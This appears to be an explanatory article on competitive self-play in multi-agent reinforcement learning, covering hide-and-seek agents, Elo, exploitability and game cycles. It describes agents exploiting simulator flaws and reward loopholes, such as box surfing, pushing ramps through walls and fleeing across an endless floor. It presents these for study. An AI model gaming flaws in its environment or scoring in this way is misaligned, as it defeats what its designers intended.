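# Emergent Strategies and Exploits in Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

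## What is competitive self-play, and why does it surprise its designers?

Competitive self-play is a method of training an agent by having it play a game against current or past copies of itself and adjust its play according to the results. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, list Go, chess, poker and video games among the settings where self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned Generals.io, an online strategy game about capturing territory, without human demonstrations. The agent held first place on the public one-against-one ranking over a two-month deployment and beat the strongest human players.

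The designers of a competitive self-play system write the rules of the game and how it is scored. The strategies emerge during training, and the designers often do not expect them.

### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment (everything outside the agent), acts, and receives a reward, a number that reflects how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as a mapping from states to actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. During training, the agent acts for a while, the learning algorithm makes actions that led to better-than-expected rewards more probable and others less probable, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy.

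Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as games of chess, that each start afresh and end at some terminal point. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … . Designers often multiply rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay, so that early success counts for more. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

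*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) shows how little a reward needs to contain, using a simulated game of hide-and-seek between competing agents. An episode lasts 240 time steps. For the first 40 per cent, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, the hiders get +1 at each step if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far from the play area loses 10 points. The scene contains boxes and ramps, but agents earn nothing for touching them.

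### When the environment contains another learner

With a single learner, the environment usually responds to an action with fixed probabilities, but a second learner can make those probabilities change. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game moves from situation s to situation s′ when agent one does a and agent two does b, and let π₂(b | s) be the probability that agent two chooses b in situation s. Agent one controls only a, so the probability it faces of reaching s′ is the sum, over all b, of π₂(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b). The rules of the game, T, stay fixed, but π₂ shifts whenever agent two learns something, which changes agent one's task.

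Murphy calls such an environment non-stationary. Proofs that single-agent learning converges assume a stationary environment, so they no longer apply. In 2007, Shoham and colleagues listed five desirable properties for learning in general games, including convergence to a steady strategy in self-play and a guaranteed minimum payoff. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no existing algorithm has all five.

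Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show the effect in numbers. A win earns 1 and a loss earns -1, so the game is zero-sum, meaning the players' rewards always add up to zero. Suppose the opponent plays rock 60 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. Rock then earns nothing on average, scissors loses 0.4 a round, and paper gains 0.4 (0.6 from beating rock, less 0.2 from losing to scissors). The best response, meaning the strategy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent, is to play paper every time. But once the opponent learns to answer with scissors every time, this policy loses 1 a round, even though it hasn't changed.

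A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with equal probability. Any strategy averages zero against a player who does this, so an opponent has nothing to exploit. But the random player also averages zero against an opponent who always plays rock.

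In general-sum games, the players' rewards need not cancel out. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners, interrogated separately, can each stay silent or betray the other. In Murphy's version, each serves one year in jail if both stay silent and three if both betray; if only one betrays, that one goes free and the other serves five. Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does. Mutual betrayal is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. It is stable, but it leaves both prisoners worse off than if they had both stayed silent.

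Standard optimisation methods can compute an equilibrium for a small two-player zero-sum game from its table of payoffs. For Go or a simulated air battle, that table would be too large to write out, but self-play can search for strong strategies in games of that size.

### Self-play and the autocurriculum

In a symmetric game, one policy can play both sides. In Murphy's chess example, x is the positions of one player's pieces and y is the positions of the other's. The policy receives (x, y) when it plays the first side and (y, x) when it plays the second. The opponent then counts as part of the environment, so an ordinary single-agent algorithm can train the policy.

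Self-play also gives the agent an opponent of suitable strength. A beginner learns little from playing a grandmaster, who wins whatever the beginner tries, and the grandmaster learns little too. A copy of the agent matches its strength and improves at the same rate. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) add that an agent in self-play learns to exploit its own errors, which forces it to correct them. They give TD-Gammon, the first program to play backgammon competitively against human experts, as an early example.

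The same paper introduced the term autocurriculum. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a researcher arranges to guide learning. In an autocurriculum, the agents generate the sequence themselves, because each agent that adapts gives the others a new task. Leibo and colleagues first describe a solitary player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much of it as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the players obstruct each other on the same grid, and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

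In a two-player zero-sum game, the process starts when player two changes strategy in a way that alters player one's best response. Player one's old policy now earns less reward, and pursuing reward leads it into situations it has not met before. Once it has learned the new response, player two faces the same problem. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". Each agent finds new behaviour without deliberate experimentation because its opponent keeps making the old behaviour less rewarding.

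Self-play can cycle through strategies without improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to paper is scissors, to scissors is rock, and to rock is paper again. Similar cycles can occur in much richer games, and they may leave a policy with high exploitability, meaning that a best response would gain a great deal against it. Leibo and colleagues are more hopeful about Go and chess, where self-play does seem to keep producing new ideas, though not all of them last. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, rediscovered several standard sequences of moves known to human experts and later discarded some of them for new variants. Whether competition can make skills build on one another indefinitely is a separate question, and *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) concludes that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation".

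### Three kinds of surprise

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) defines surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. Surprise in this sense depends on the observer as well as the program, and it is easy to underrate in hindsight. A program can surprise its own author because, for many programs, no one can find out the result without running them. In self-play, designers can also be surprised because they set only the first task, and the later ones depend on what the agents learn.

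The 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected come from evolutionary search, which copies candidate programs with random changes and favours those with the highest scores. Reinforcement learning changes its policies differently, but it also favours whatever behaviour raises the score. Sometimes the score doesn't measure what the designers want. When Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, some of them grew tall and fell over. Competitive games leave less room for this mistake, because the designers usually want the agents to win. Surprises in these games are easier to sort by what the win depends on.

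A novel strategy is one that the designers did not foresee and that wins within the rules as they intended them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, sacrifices chess pieces for positional advantage in ways that surprised human players. Leibo and colleagues report that this style has influenced professional chess. That is good evidence that the strategy is sound, because an idea that also works for other players against other opponents is unlikely to depend on a quirk of AlphaZero's training partner.

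A simulator exploit is a strategy that wins by using a flaw or unintended feature of the simulated world. Sims's simulator calculated motion in separate time steps, which worked well for ordinary movement but built up errors at high speeds. Some of his swimming creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that these errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The best-known case from competitive self-play is "box surfing", in which the seekers in a game of hide-and-seek ride on top of a box while moving it.

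An opponent exploit beats a particular policy by targeting its blind spot, but may lose to weaker players. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an unlimited board. One entry, produced by evolutionary search, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its rivals expanded their stored boards to include the distant stone, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. A child playing on paper could have ignored the stone and gained a free move. Researchers have since found blind spots in far stronger players, including KataGo, a superhuman Go program.

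The distinction matters because it predicts what will end the behaviour. A simulator exploit should vanish when someone fixes the simulator, and it is useless wherever the flaw is absent. After Sims fixed his physics, the creatures developed other ways of moving that broke no physical laws. But one fix may not be enough. Lehman and colleagues also describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that placed every atom at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next run violated a different physical law, and they then gave up the collaboration.

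Correcting the simulator does not stop an opponent exploit, which works against that opponent in any simulator until the opponent's flaw is fixed. The tic-tac-toe trick would have worked on any computer, but would have stopped working once the other students changed how their programs stored the board. A novel strategy still works after both the simulator and the opponent's flaw are fixed, although opponents may learn to counter it. These cases can be hard to tell apart from a single match. The distant move was legal, and from the results alone it looked like strong play. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to change the opponent or the simulator and see whether the advantage remains.

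People concerned with autonomous weapons have reason to study these games, because two armed forces may each field a policy trained without access to the other's. Each force would have to train against a stand-in, either copies of its own agent or a guess at the enemy's, and its policy would learn to respond to that stand-in. The policy might seem stronger than it is because the simulator differs from the battlefield or the stand-in differs from the enemy. Its weaknesses could stay hidden until the enemy's policy exposed them, by design or by accident. Related civilian work already faces the problem of narrow training. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns in its background on self-play that an agent may overfit to a single opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. In games, researchers can study such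 failures safely by holding one policy fixed, training another against it for as long as they like, and counting the losses.

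## How did hide-and-seek agents learn to exploit the physics of their world?

The hide-and-seek agents found flaws in their simulated physics through the same trial and error that taught them to hide. Any behaviour that won more points became more likely, whether or not it would have worked in the real world. Researchers at OpenAI, the AI company that built the game in 2019, expected the agents to build forts but did not expect seekers to ride boxes across the arena or hiders to push ramps out through its walls.

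### Earlier contests in simulated physics

Evolutionary search had already exploited faulty physics without an opponent. Lehman and colleagues describe Karl Sims's jumping creatures, which knocked the corners of two body parts together to trigger a collision error that threw them into the air. In a later experiment, evolution shrank simulated soft robots to a few cells. The simulator used longer time steps for smaller bodies, so a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps. When the simulator pushed the cells back out, it added energy that made the robots vibrate across the floor. To stop this, the experimenters raised the minimum body size, added damping and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

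Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, added an opponent. They used MuJoCo, the physics engine that later ran hide-and-seek, to simulate a humanoid with 17 powered joints and a four-legged "ant" with eight. In their sumo game, an agent earned 1,000 points for knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring, and lost 1,000 for a defeat or a draw. Because an agent that can't stand almost never wins by luck, the researchers also gave small rewards for basics such as staying upright, and gradually reduced these to zero over the first 10 to 15 per cent of training.

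The humanoids developed a stable fighting stance and butted each other with their heads. In another run, one agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. In a penalty-kick game, the kicker learned to feint by moving quickly left and right near the ball. Nobody had rewarded any of these moves directly. Some of the sumo agent's skill also carried over to a simulated wind it had not encountered in training. At the weakest force, it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk.

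With long training, however, policies overfitted to their own opponent and did worse against opponents from other runs, a mild form of learning to exploit an opponent. Humanoids that always faced the latest version of their opponent won 25 per cent of games against agents trained in other ways, while those that faced versions from the more recent half of training won 63 per cent. Training three policies together, each meeting the others at random, also produced stronger humanoids but made little difference to the ants.

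This line of work has since extended to physical robots. *RoboStriker* (2026) describes humanoid boxing policies learned through a form of self-play and then run on real Unitree G1 robots. Its agents choose among movements that a pretrained motion model can produce, which should make physically absurd movements less likely.

### The rules of the game

Baker and colleagues gave their hide-and-seek agents objects to move, whereas the sumo agents had only their bodies. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps, three to nine movable boxes and a random layout of fixed walls and rooms. At least three of the boxes are elongated, which makes them useful as barriers.

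An agent is a round body that moves by applying a force to itself. It can grab the nearest object in front of it or lock that object in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The agent sees whatever is in its line of sight within a 135-degree cone, and it measures the distance to its surroundings with 30 range sensors.

The hiders have a preparation phase for the first 96 steps, while the seekers cannot move. Since the score depends only on whether a seeker can see any hider, moving a box helps a team only if it changes who can see whom.

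### Six stages

At first, the hiders ran away as the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began using the preparation phase to build forts that the seekers couldn't see into or enter. They pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them in place. They often divided the work, with each hider bringing its own box.

The seekers needed another 75 million episodes to learn to drag a ramp to the fort, run up it and jump in. The hiders countered this after only 10 million more by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building the fort. The difference in speed makes sense because a seeker gains nothing from a ramp until it has completed a long and specific sequence of actions, whereas the hiders had already learned to move and lock objects.

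After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, get onto the box and ride it to the fort, a strategy called box surfing. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which draws on interviews with the team, reports that box surfing surprised them, unlike the first four stages. In the sixth stage, which the article dates to 458 million episodes, the hiders learned to lock all the unused boxes before building their fort.

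The hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered the sixth-stage strategy of locking everything, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than one, and three locked 36 per cent more.

### Why a seeker could ride a box

A person standing on a box cannot move it across a room by walking. Each step pushes the box backward as hard as it pushes the person forward, so the steps exert no net force on the two together.

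Two rules in the simulator let seekers ride on boxes and look over walls. When an agent chose to move, the simulator applied a force to its body, whether or not the agent was touching the ground. Grabbing bound the agent to the nearest object, even one underneath it. A seeker standing on a box could therefore take the box along by grabbing and moving at the same time. Each rule was a harmless simplification for an agent on the floor. The boxes were too tall to climb directly, but seekers could still reach the top using ramps that the hiders had locked as a defence.

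Box surfing counts as a simulator exploit because it would have disappeared if the designers had let agents push themselves only while touching the ground. The flaw was in how the designers specified the agents' movement, and the simulator correctly computed the effect of the force they had specified. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection, is therefore slightly inaccurate in calling surfing a bug in the physics simulator.

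Quanta Magazine describes surfing more favourably, as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined, and OpenAI wrote of strategies that "we did not know our environment supported". Baker and colleagues count it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should avoid. But they left the movement rule in place, and the hiders found a counter using ordinary legal moves, so in that respect the flaw worked like any other rule of the game.

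Surf defence is harder to classify as either a novel strategy or an exploit. Locking a box is legal, physically sensible and what the designers built the lock for. But the hiders locked every spare box in response to surfing, and they would have had much less reason to do so in a simulator without the flaw that made surfing possible. Two of the six stages therefore depended on a design mistake. The other four would make sense in a real playground, and the designers expected them.

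### Running away and removing ramps

Some unintended behaviours are not among the six stages. In early versions of the game, the floor stretched on forever. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run backward with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. In captions reproduced by the technology site Packt Hub, OpenAI described the same trick, but with a box and only "in rare cases".

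The researchers responded by enclosing the play area and adding the 10-point penalty for leaving an 18-metre square. Dharna and colleagues considered classing endless running as a flaw in the reward, but put it with flaws in the environment because the fix had changed both the reward and the environment. Endless running is a simulator exploit by definition because it uses an unintended feature of the simulated world, but it breaks no law of physics, and children playing in an open field could do the same. When Baker and colleagues later trained single hiders in worlds without walls, the hiders again ran away behind boxes, and the researchers recorded this as one of the less sophisticated strategies.

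In a clearer case, the hiders learned to remove a ramp by pushing it into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, until it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. Quanta Magazine describes the simulator as preventing impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, but that protection evidently did not extend to ramps. In a simpler, single-room version of the game, Baker and colleagues took points away from agents that carried objects outside, which would discourage the trick without fixing the physics.

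The seekers also exploited ramps, launching themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. This may be the same kind of error that moved the soft robots, in which a simulator lets two solid objects overlap and then forces them apart. But using a ramp to get over a wall is also the intended third stage, so a launch differs from a jump only in degree. One way to distinguish them would be to compare the seeker's energy before and after. If it leaves the ramp with more energy than its run-up and pushing could have supplied, the simulator added the rest.

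In one variant of the game, the hiders developed a surprising strategy that didn't rely on an error in the simulation. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets across the middle of an arena and rewarded two seekers for collecting them and three hiders for preventing it. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, after about 70 billion steps of experience, the hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, and to wall them in with boxes. Two hiders did the pushing, while the third followed at a distance and quickly fetched a box once they had finished, without blocking the other two hiders' way out.

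Trapping the seekers is the experiment's best candidate for a novel strategy, because it uses only solid boxes and ordinary pushing. A critic could still call it cheating to shove an opponent who is frozen during the preparation phase. The designers meant that phase to give the hiders time to arrange the scene, and had not considered that the hiders might move the seekers too.

None of these behaviours is clearly an opponent exploit. The first forts worked only because the seekers had not yet learned to use ramps, but the hiders kept building forts after the seekers had learned to. The teams also improved together, so their results do not measure how well a fixed team of hiders would do against seekers trained specifically to beat it.

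### What progress depended on

The six stages appeared only under some conditions. One was a large batch, which is the amount of experience the learning algorithm uses for each update. The standard batch held 64,000 short sequences of ten steps. With that batch and a network of 1.6 million parameters, the agents took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach ramp defence, which took 34 hours. (The rounded figures for the first four stages add up to less, 110 million.) Halving the batch made training slower but hardly changed the number of episodes needed. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not reach ramp defence in their allotted episodes, though they might have with more.

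Training also used a second network, which estimated how much reward each agent could expect. This network received the full state of the game, including what the agent could not see. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what the agent could see, the agents never got past ramp use on the same computing budget.

Variety in the training worlds mattered as well. Engineers use similar random variation to prepare policies for real hardware, but here its main effect was on which strategies appeared at all. Baker and colleagues removed it piece by piece, with these results:

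| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

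Walls made the largest difference. With random walls, even one hider against one seeker went through all six stages, with the same seven boxes every time. Without walls, larger teams stopped at ramp defence and single agents never used a ramp. One likely reason is that a hider can finish a fort with two boxes and an existing wall, but on open ground it has to build every side.

Competition also seems to have directed the agents towards useful behaviour. Baker and colleagues trained other agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely visited. When the reward depended only on the boxes' positions, these agents moved boxes a lot but with no apparent purpose. When it depended on everything a hide-and-seek agent observes, they moved the boxes much less, because they had many easier ways to reach new situations.

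Simulating hide-and-seek takes less computing time than it did in 2019. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the environment to run at over 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, simulating 31.7 billion steps would take less than five hours, not counting learning time.

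### Skills that did not travel far

Baker and colleagues devised five single-agent tests in the same simulated world to find out what the agents had learned beyond winning. In one, an agent watched six boxes slide out of sight and had to predict how many had gone each way. In another, it had to find a box, lock it and return to where it started. A third test required it to lock four boxes in an order it had to discover. In the fourth, it had to place boxes on marked sites, and in the fifth, it had to build a shelter around a cylinder.

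For the counting test, the researchers left the hide-and-seek network unchanged and trained only a small added component to output the answer. For the other tests, they continued training the whole network on the new task. They compared it with a network trained from scratch and with one from the agents rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek network did slightly better than both on the two locking tasks and on placing boxes at marked sites, but was slightly worse at counting than the network from the exploring agents.

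On the shelter task, agents that had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games learned to build one around a cylinder slightly more slowly than a network that had never built anything, and ended at the same level. On both building tasks, networks taken from the first stage, before the agents used any tools, did about as well as those from later stages. Memory did improve with training, and on the task of locking a box and returning, a network from the sixth stage scored 20 per cent better than one from the first.

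Baker and colleagues suspect that the network stores its skills in a tangled form, which makes it hard to reuse one skill separately through further training. The agents handled small changes to the original game better. Without further training, the hiders' reward declined only gradually when there were four to six hiders instead of at most three, or three or four ramps instead of two.

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them an animal's ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The building tests suggest that these agents were fitted to a niche. Wojciech Jaśkowski of the Swiss company Nnaisense was sceptical for a different reason, seeing no groundbreaking method in the experiment after what self-play had already achieved in the video games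 Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

Baker and colleagues wrote that the game's range of strategies is inherently bounded and would probably not exceed the six they had found. They had earlier predicted that ramp defence would be the last strategy, but were wrong because they overlooked a property of their simulator, and they could be wrong again if they missed another. Even so, a game with two ramps and at most nine boxes must have a limited number of useful strategies.

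### Pretrained agents play the same game

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with a pretrained AI model that already knew what a ramp was. The model saw the world only as generated video from its own viewpoint and acted by writing short Python programs. One hider prepared the scene, then one seeker took over. The model improved through notes: after each round of five games, the hider and seeker reviewed them and wrote down lessons for the next round.

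The hiders were building shelters by round 4, within 20 games, and the seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10, within 50 games. After one jump fell short, a seeker moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. The 2019 agents had needed about 25 million episodes to build shelters and about 100 million to use ramps.

The abstract of *AgentGarten* presents this contrast as a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but the paper says the numbers should not be read as a direct ratio. The 2019 agents started from random networks and had to discover that objects could be useful at all, although they received exact positions and the new agents did not. The pretrained model already had general knowledge of tools and space, and its training data may have included accounts of the original experiment, which was widely known. It mainly had to turn that knowledge into movements that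 worked. The milestones that Chi and colleagues report end with ramp use, so they do not show whether such an agent would discover an exploit like box surfing. That exploit depends on a quirk of one simulator, which general knowledge of boxes and ramps would not reveal.

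## Why does self-play go in circles, and how is a policy's weakness measured?

Hide-and-seek moved through six stages, but self-play can also return to where it began. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the best response to its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version is as exploitable as the game allows, because an opponent who knows its move can win every round. A designer who tracked only results against the previous version would miss this and see success at every update, because each version always beats the one before it.

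Neural networks trained by self-play can also go in circles, even though they change in small steps. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) gives a minimal example in which player one chooses a number x, player two chooses a number y, and player one receives x × y from player two. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players keep adjusting their numbers in whichever direction increases their own payoff, x changes at a rate of y and y changes at a rate of −x, so the point (x, y) circles the equilibrium without getting closer. Player two has to relearn its response whenever x changes sign.

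### What a rating hides

Designers often track progress with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The system predicts that player A will beat player B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about 91 per cent of games. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected.

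If rock, paper and scissors play one another equally often, each wins half its games, and all three end up with about the same Elo rating. Elo then predicts an even contest between paper and rock, even though paper always wins. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a paper on a software library of games and learning algorithms, gives this as a case that Elo cannot handle.

Ratings also depend on which strategies are in the pool. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of adding a second copy of scissors to a pool of rock, paper and scissors. Rock now beats two of its three opponents and paper beats only one, so Elo would rank rock first and paper last, although no strategy has improved.

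*α-Rank* (2019) instead simulates a population in which strategies tend to displace the ones they beat. In rock-paper-scissors, the population spends a third of its time on each move. This gives a three-way tie, as Elo does, but the calculation keeps track of which move displaces which, information that a single rating per player discards.

### Transitive and cyclic parts

Balduzzi and colleagues show how to separate the part of a game that ratings capture from the part they miss. Let the score φ(v, w) be policy v's probability of beating policy w, minus ½. A policy that wins 70 per cent of the time scores 0.2, and its opponent scores −0.2.

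A game is transitive if every policy v has a rating f(v) such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). It is cyclic if, for every policy v, the average of φ(v, w) over all opponents w is zero, so a policy that beats some opponents must lose to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

Suppose that A beats B in 70 per cent of games, B beats C in 70 per cent, and A beats C in 60 per cent. These results rank A above B and B above C, but they also contain a weak rock-paper-scissors cycle. If each score is the win rate minus 0.5, A's average score, counting a zero against itself, is (0 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.1, while B's is 0 and C's is −0.1. The differences between these averages predict margins of 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C, and 0.2 for A over C. Subtracting these predictions from the actual scores leaves A ahead of B, B ahead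 of C, and C ahead of A, each by 0.1.

Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game as a purely cyclic example. Each policy is a point on a disc, with coordinates (v₁, v₂), and its score against another point w is φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. A point beats everything less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everything less than half a turn clockwise. If three points are evenly spaced at a distance of 1 from the centre, each beats the next by 0.87, forming a cycle. The centre draws with every point and is the equilibrium. Anywhere else, a self-play learner improves fastest against its current self by moving at right angles to the line from the centre, so it circles the centre.

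Self-play works in transitive games, where an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. But designers can't easily tell from their own agents whether a game is transitive. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a seemingly useless policy may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

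### The spinning top

Few people play rock-paper-scissors or the disc game to test their skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people do play for this purpose, from noughts and crosses to StarCraft II, are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents how much strategies of similar strength cycle. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everyone. The middle is wide because average players have many styles, each good against some others. Near the upper end, skill matters more than style and the cycles shrink.

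Czarnecki and colleagues proved that many games contain enormous cycles of strategies. Suppose each player can send n bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Then about 2ⁿ strategies can each encode a different number in their early moves, decode the opponent's number, and use a shared table to determine which of them should lose on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. In noughts and crosses, n is 5.58, which is enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. In Go, n is at least 1,000, so there is a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

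These strategies are weak because they deliberately lose some games according to a code, so the proof concerns only the wide middle. The evidence for a narrow tip comes from experiments. For most of their games, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 players by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, including some programs that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium among all the players, set aside the players it included as the first cluster, and repeated this with the rest until no players were left. The clusters were largest at middling strength and smaller at both ends.

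This was a tiny sample, since noughts and crosses alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies. Search programs that differ only in depth and luck may also have fewer blind spots in common use than neural networks do. Colonel Blotto, a game designed for theorists, did not fit the shape at all. In it, two players divide a budget of coins among several areas, and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. The clusters kept growing towards the top because stronger play requires mixing more and more strategies.

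*JiangJun* (2023) found the spinning-top shape in records of real games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. It also found a cycle among three successive versions of a self-play program built like AlphaZero. The first version beat the second with a probability of 0.62, and the second beat the third with a probability of 0.54, but the first had no advantage over the third.

The shape determines how many past opponents a learner needs in training. If the training population contains a whole cluster, any new policy that beats every member must come from a stronger cluster. If it contains only part of the cluster, a new policy can beat every member and still come from the same cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this by starting with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled,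 but those above a critical size converged on the best players in almost all the real games. The disc game cycled at every population size, while a purely transitive game needed a population of only one.

Calculating the critical size is impractical for a large game. But the hypothesis explains why a good starting point helps. A learner that begins by imitating skilled humans starts above the widest part and needs fewer opponents.

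The largest check on a learned population used AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) analysed a table of results between 888 policies from its training. The paper built many two-option games from this table by giving each player a choice between one fixed policy and another drawn at random. Both players usually did better by abandoning the fixed policy if it came from early in training, and by keeping it if it came from late in training. Policies from the middle produced more cycles, in which each player's switch gave the other a reason to switch.

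Marris and colleagues conclude that this "broadly" supports the spinning top. However, all 888 policies came from one training process, so the table contains only the strategies this process found. Few cycles among late policies could mean that the game narrows near the tip, or that training stopped producing variety. The blind spots in the Go program KataGo are evidence against a narrow tip.

### Exploitability

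Exploitability measures a policy against the worst opponent it could face, so it does not depend on which opponents are in the pool. Let u(π′, π) be the average payoff to a player using policy π′ against one using π. In a two-player zero-sum game,

exploitability(π) = max over all π′ of u(π′, π) − v,

where v is the value of the game, meaning what the attacking side would earn if both sides played an equilibrium. In a symmetric game, v is zero. A policy with zero exploitability is an equilibrium strategy, and no opponent can expect to profit from it.

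Suppose a player chooses rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 25 per cent and scissors 25 per cent. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average payoff of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Always playing rock earns the opponent 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. No mixture of moves can do better than the best single move, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1.

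Some researchers measure the weakness of a set of strategies, one for each player. Martin and Sandholm define player i's regret as the most that player i could gain by changing strategy while the other players keep theirs, and add up the regrets of all the players. If both players use the rock-heavy mixture, each could gain 0.25, so the total is 0.5. Other work calls this total NashConv and divides it by the number of players to get exploitability, so figures for two-player games may differ by a factor of two between papers.

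Exploitability doesn't measure how hard the winning reply is to find, or whether any real opponent will find it. A policy with low exploitability can also be bad at punishing weak play. For example, an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors can't be exploited, but it only breaks even on average against any opponent. For a system that may face a determined adversary, worst-case performance is still a more useful measure than average performance, because a policy can do well on average against familiar opponents and still lose nearly every time to one particular reply.

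### Learning from the average of the past

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, the learner responds to the average of all its strategies so far instead of just the latest one. If it starts with rock and breaks ties by switching moves, it plays rock once and paper twice, then repeats a cycle of three scissors, three rocks and three papers. It still goes in circles, but after 12 rounds it has played four rocks, five papers and three scissors, and the best response to that mixture earns only 1/12 of a point per round. After 1,200 rounds, the best response earns only 1/1,200.

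Each move has a running total of what it would have earned against the whole record of past moves. In each round, the learner plays the move with the highest total, the leader, and adds it to the record. A move only ties with itself, so the leader's total stays the same while the totals of moves that beat it rise. The highest total can grow only when another move's total passes the leader's. The exploitability of the average strategy is this highest total divided by the number of rounds, so it shrinks as long as the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average converges to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but this does not hold for all general-sum games.

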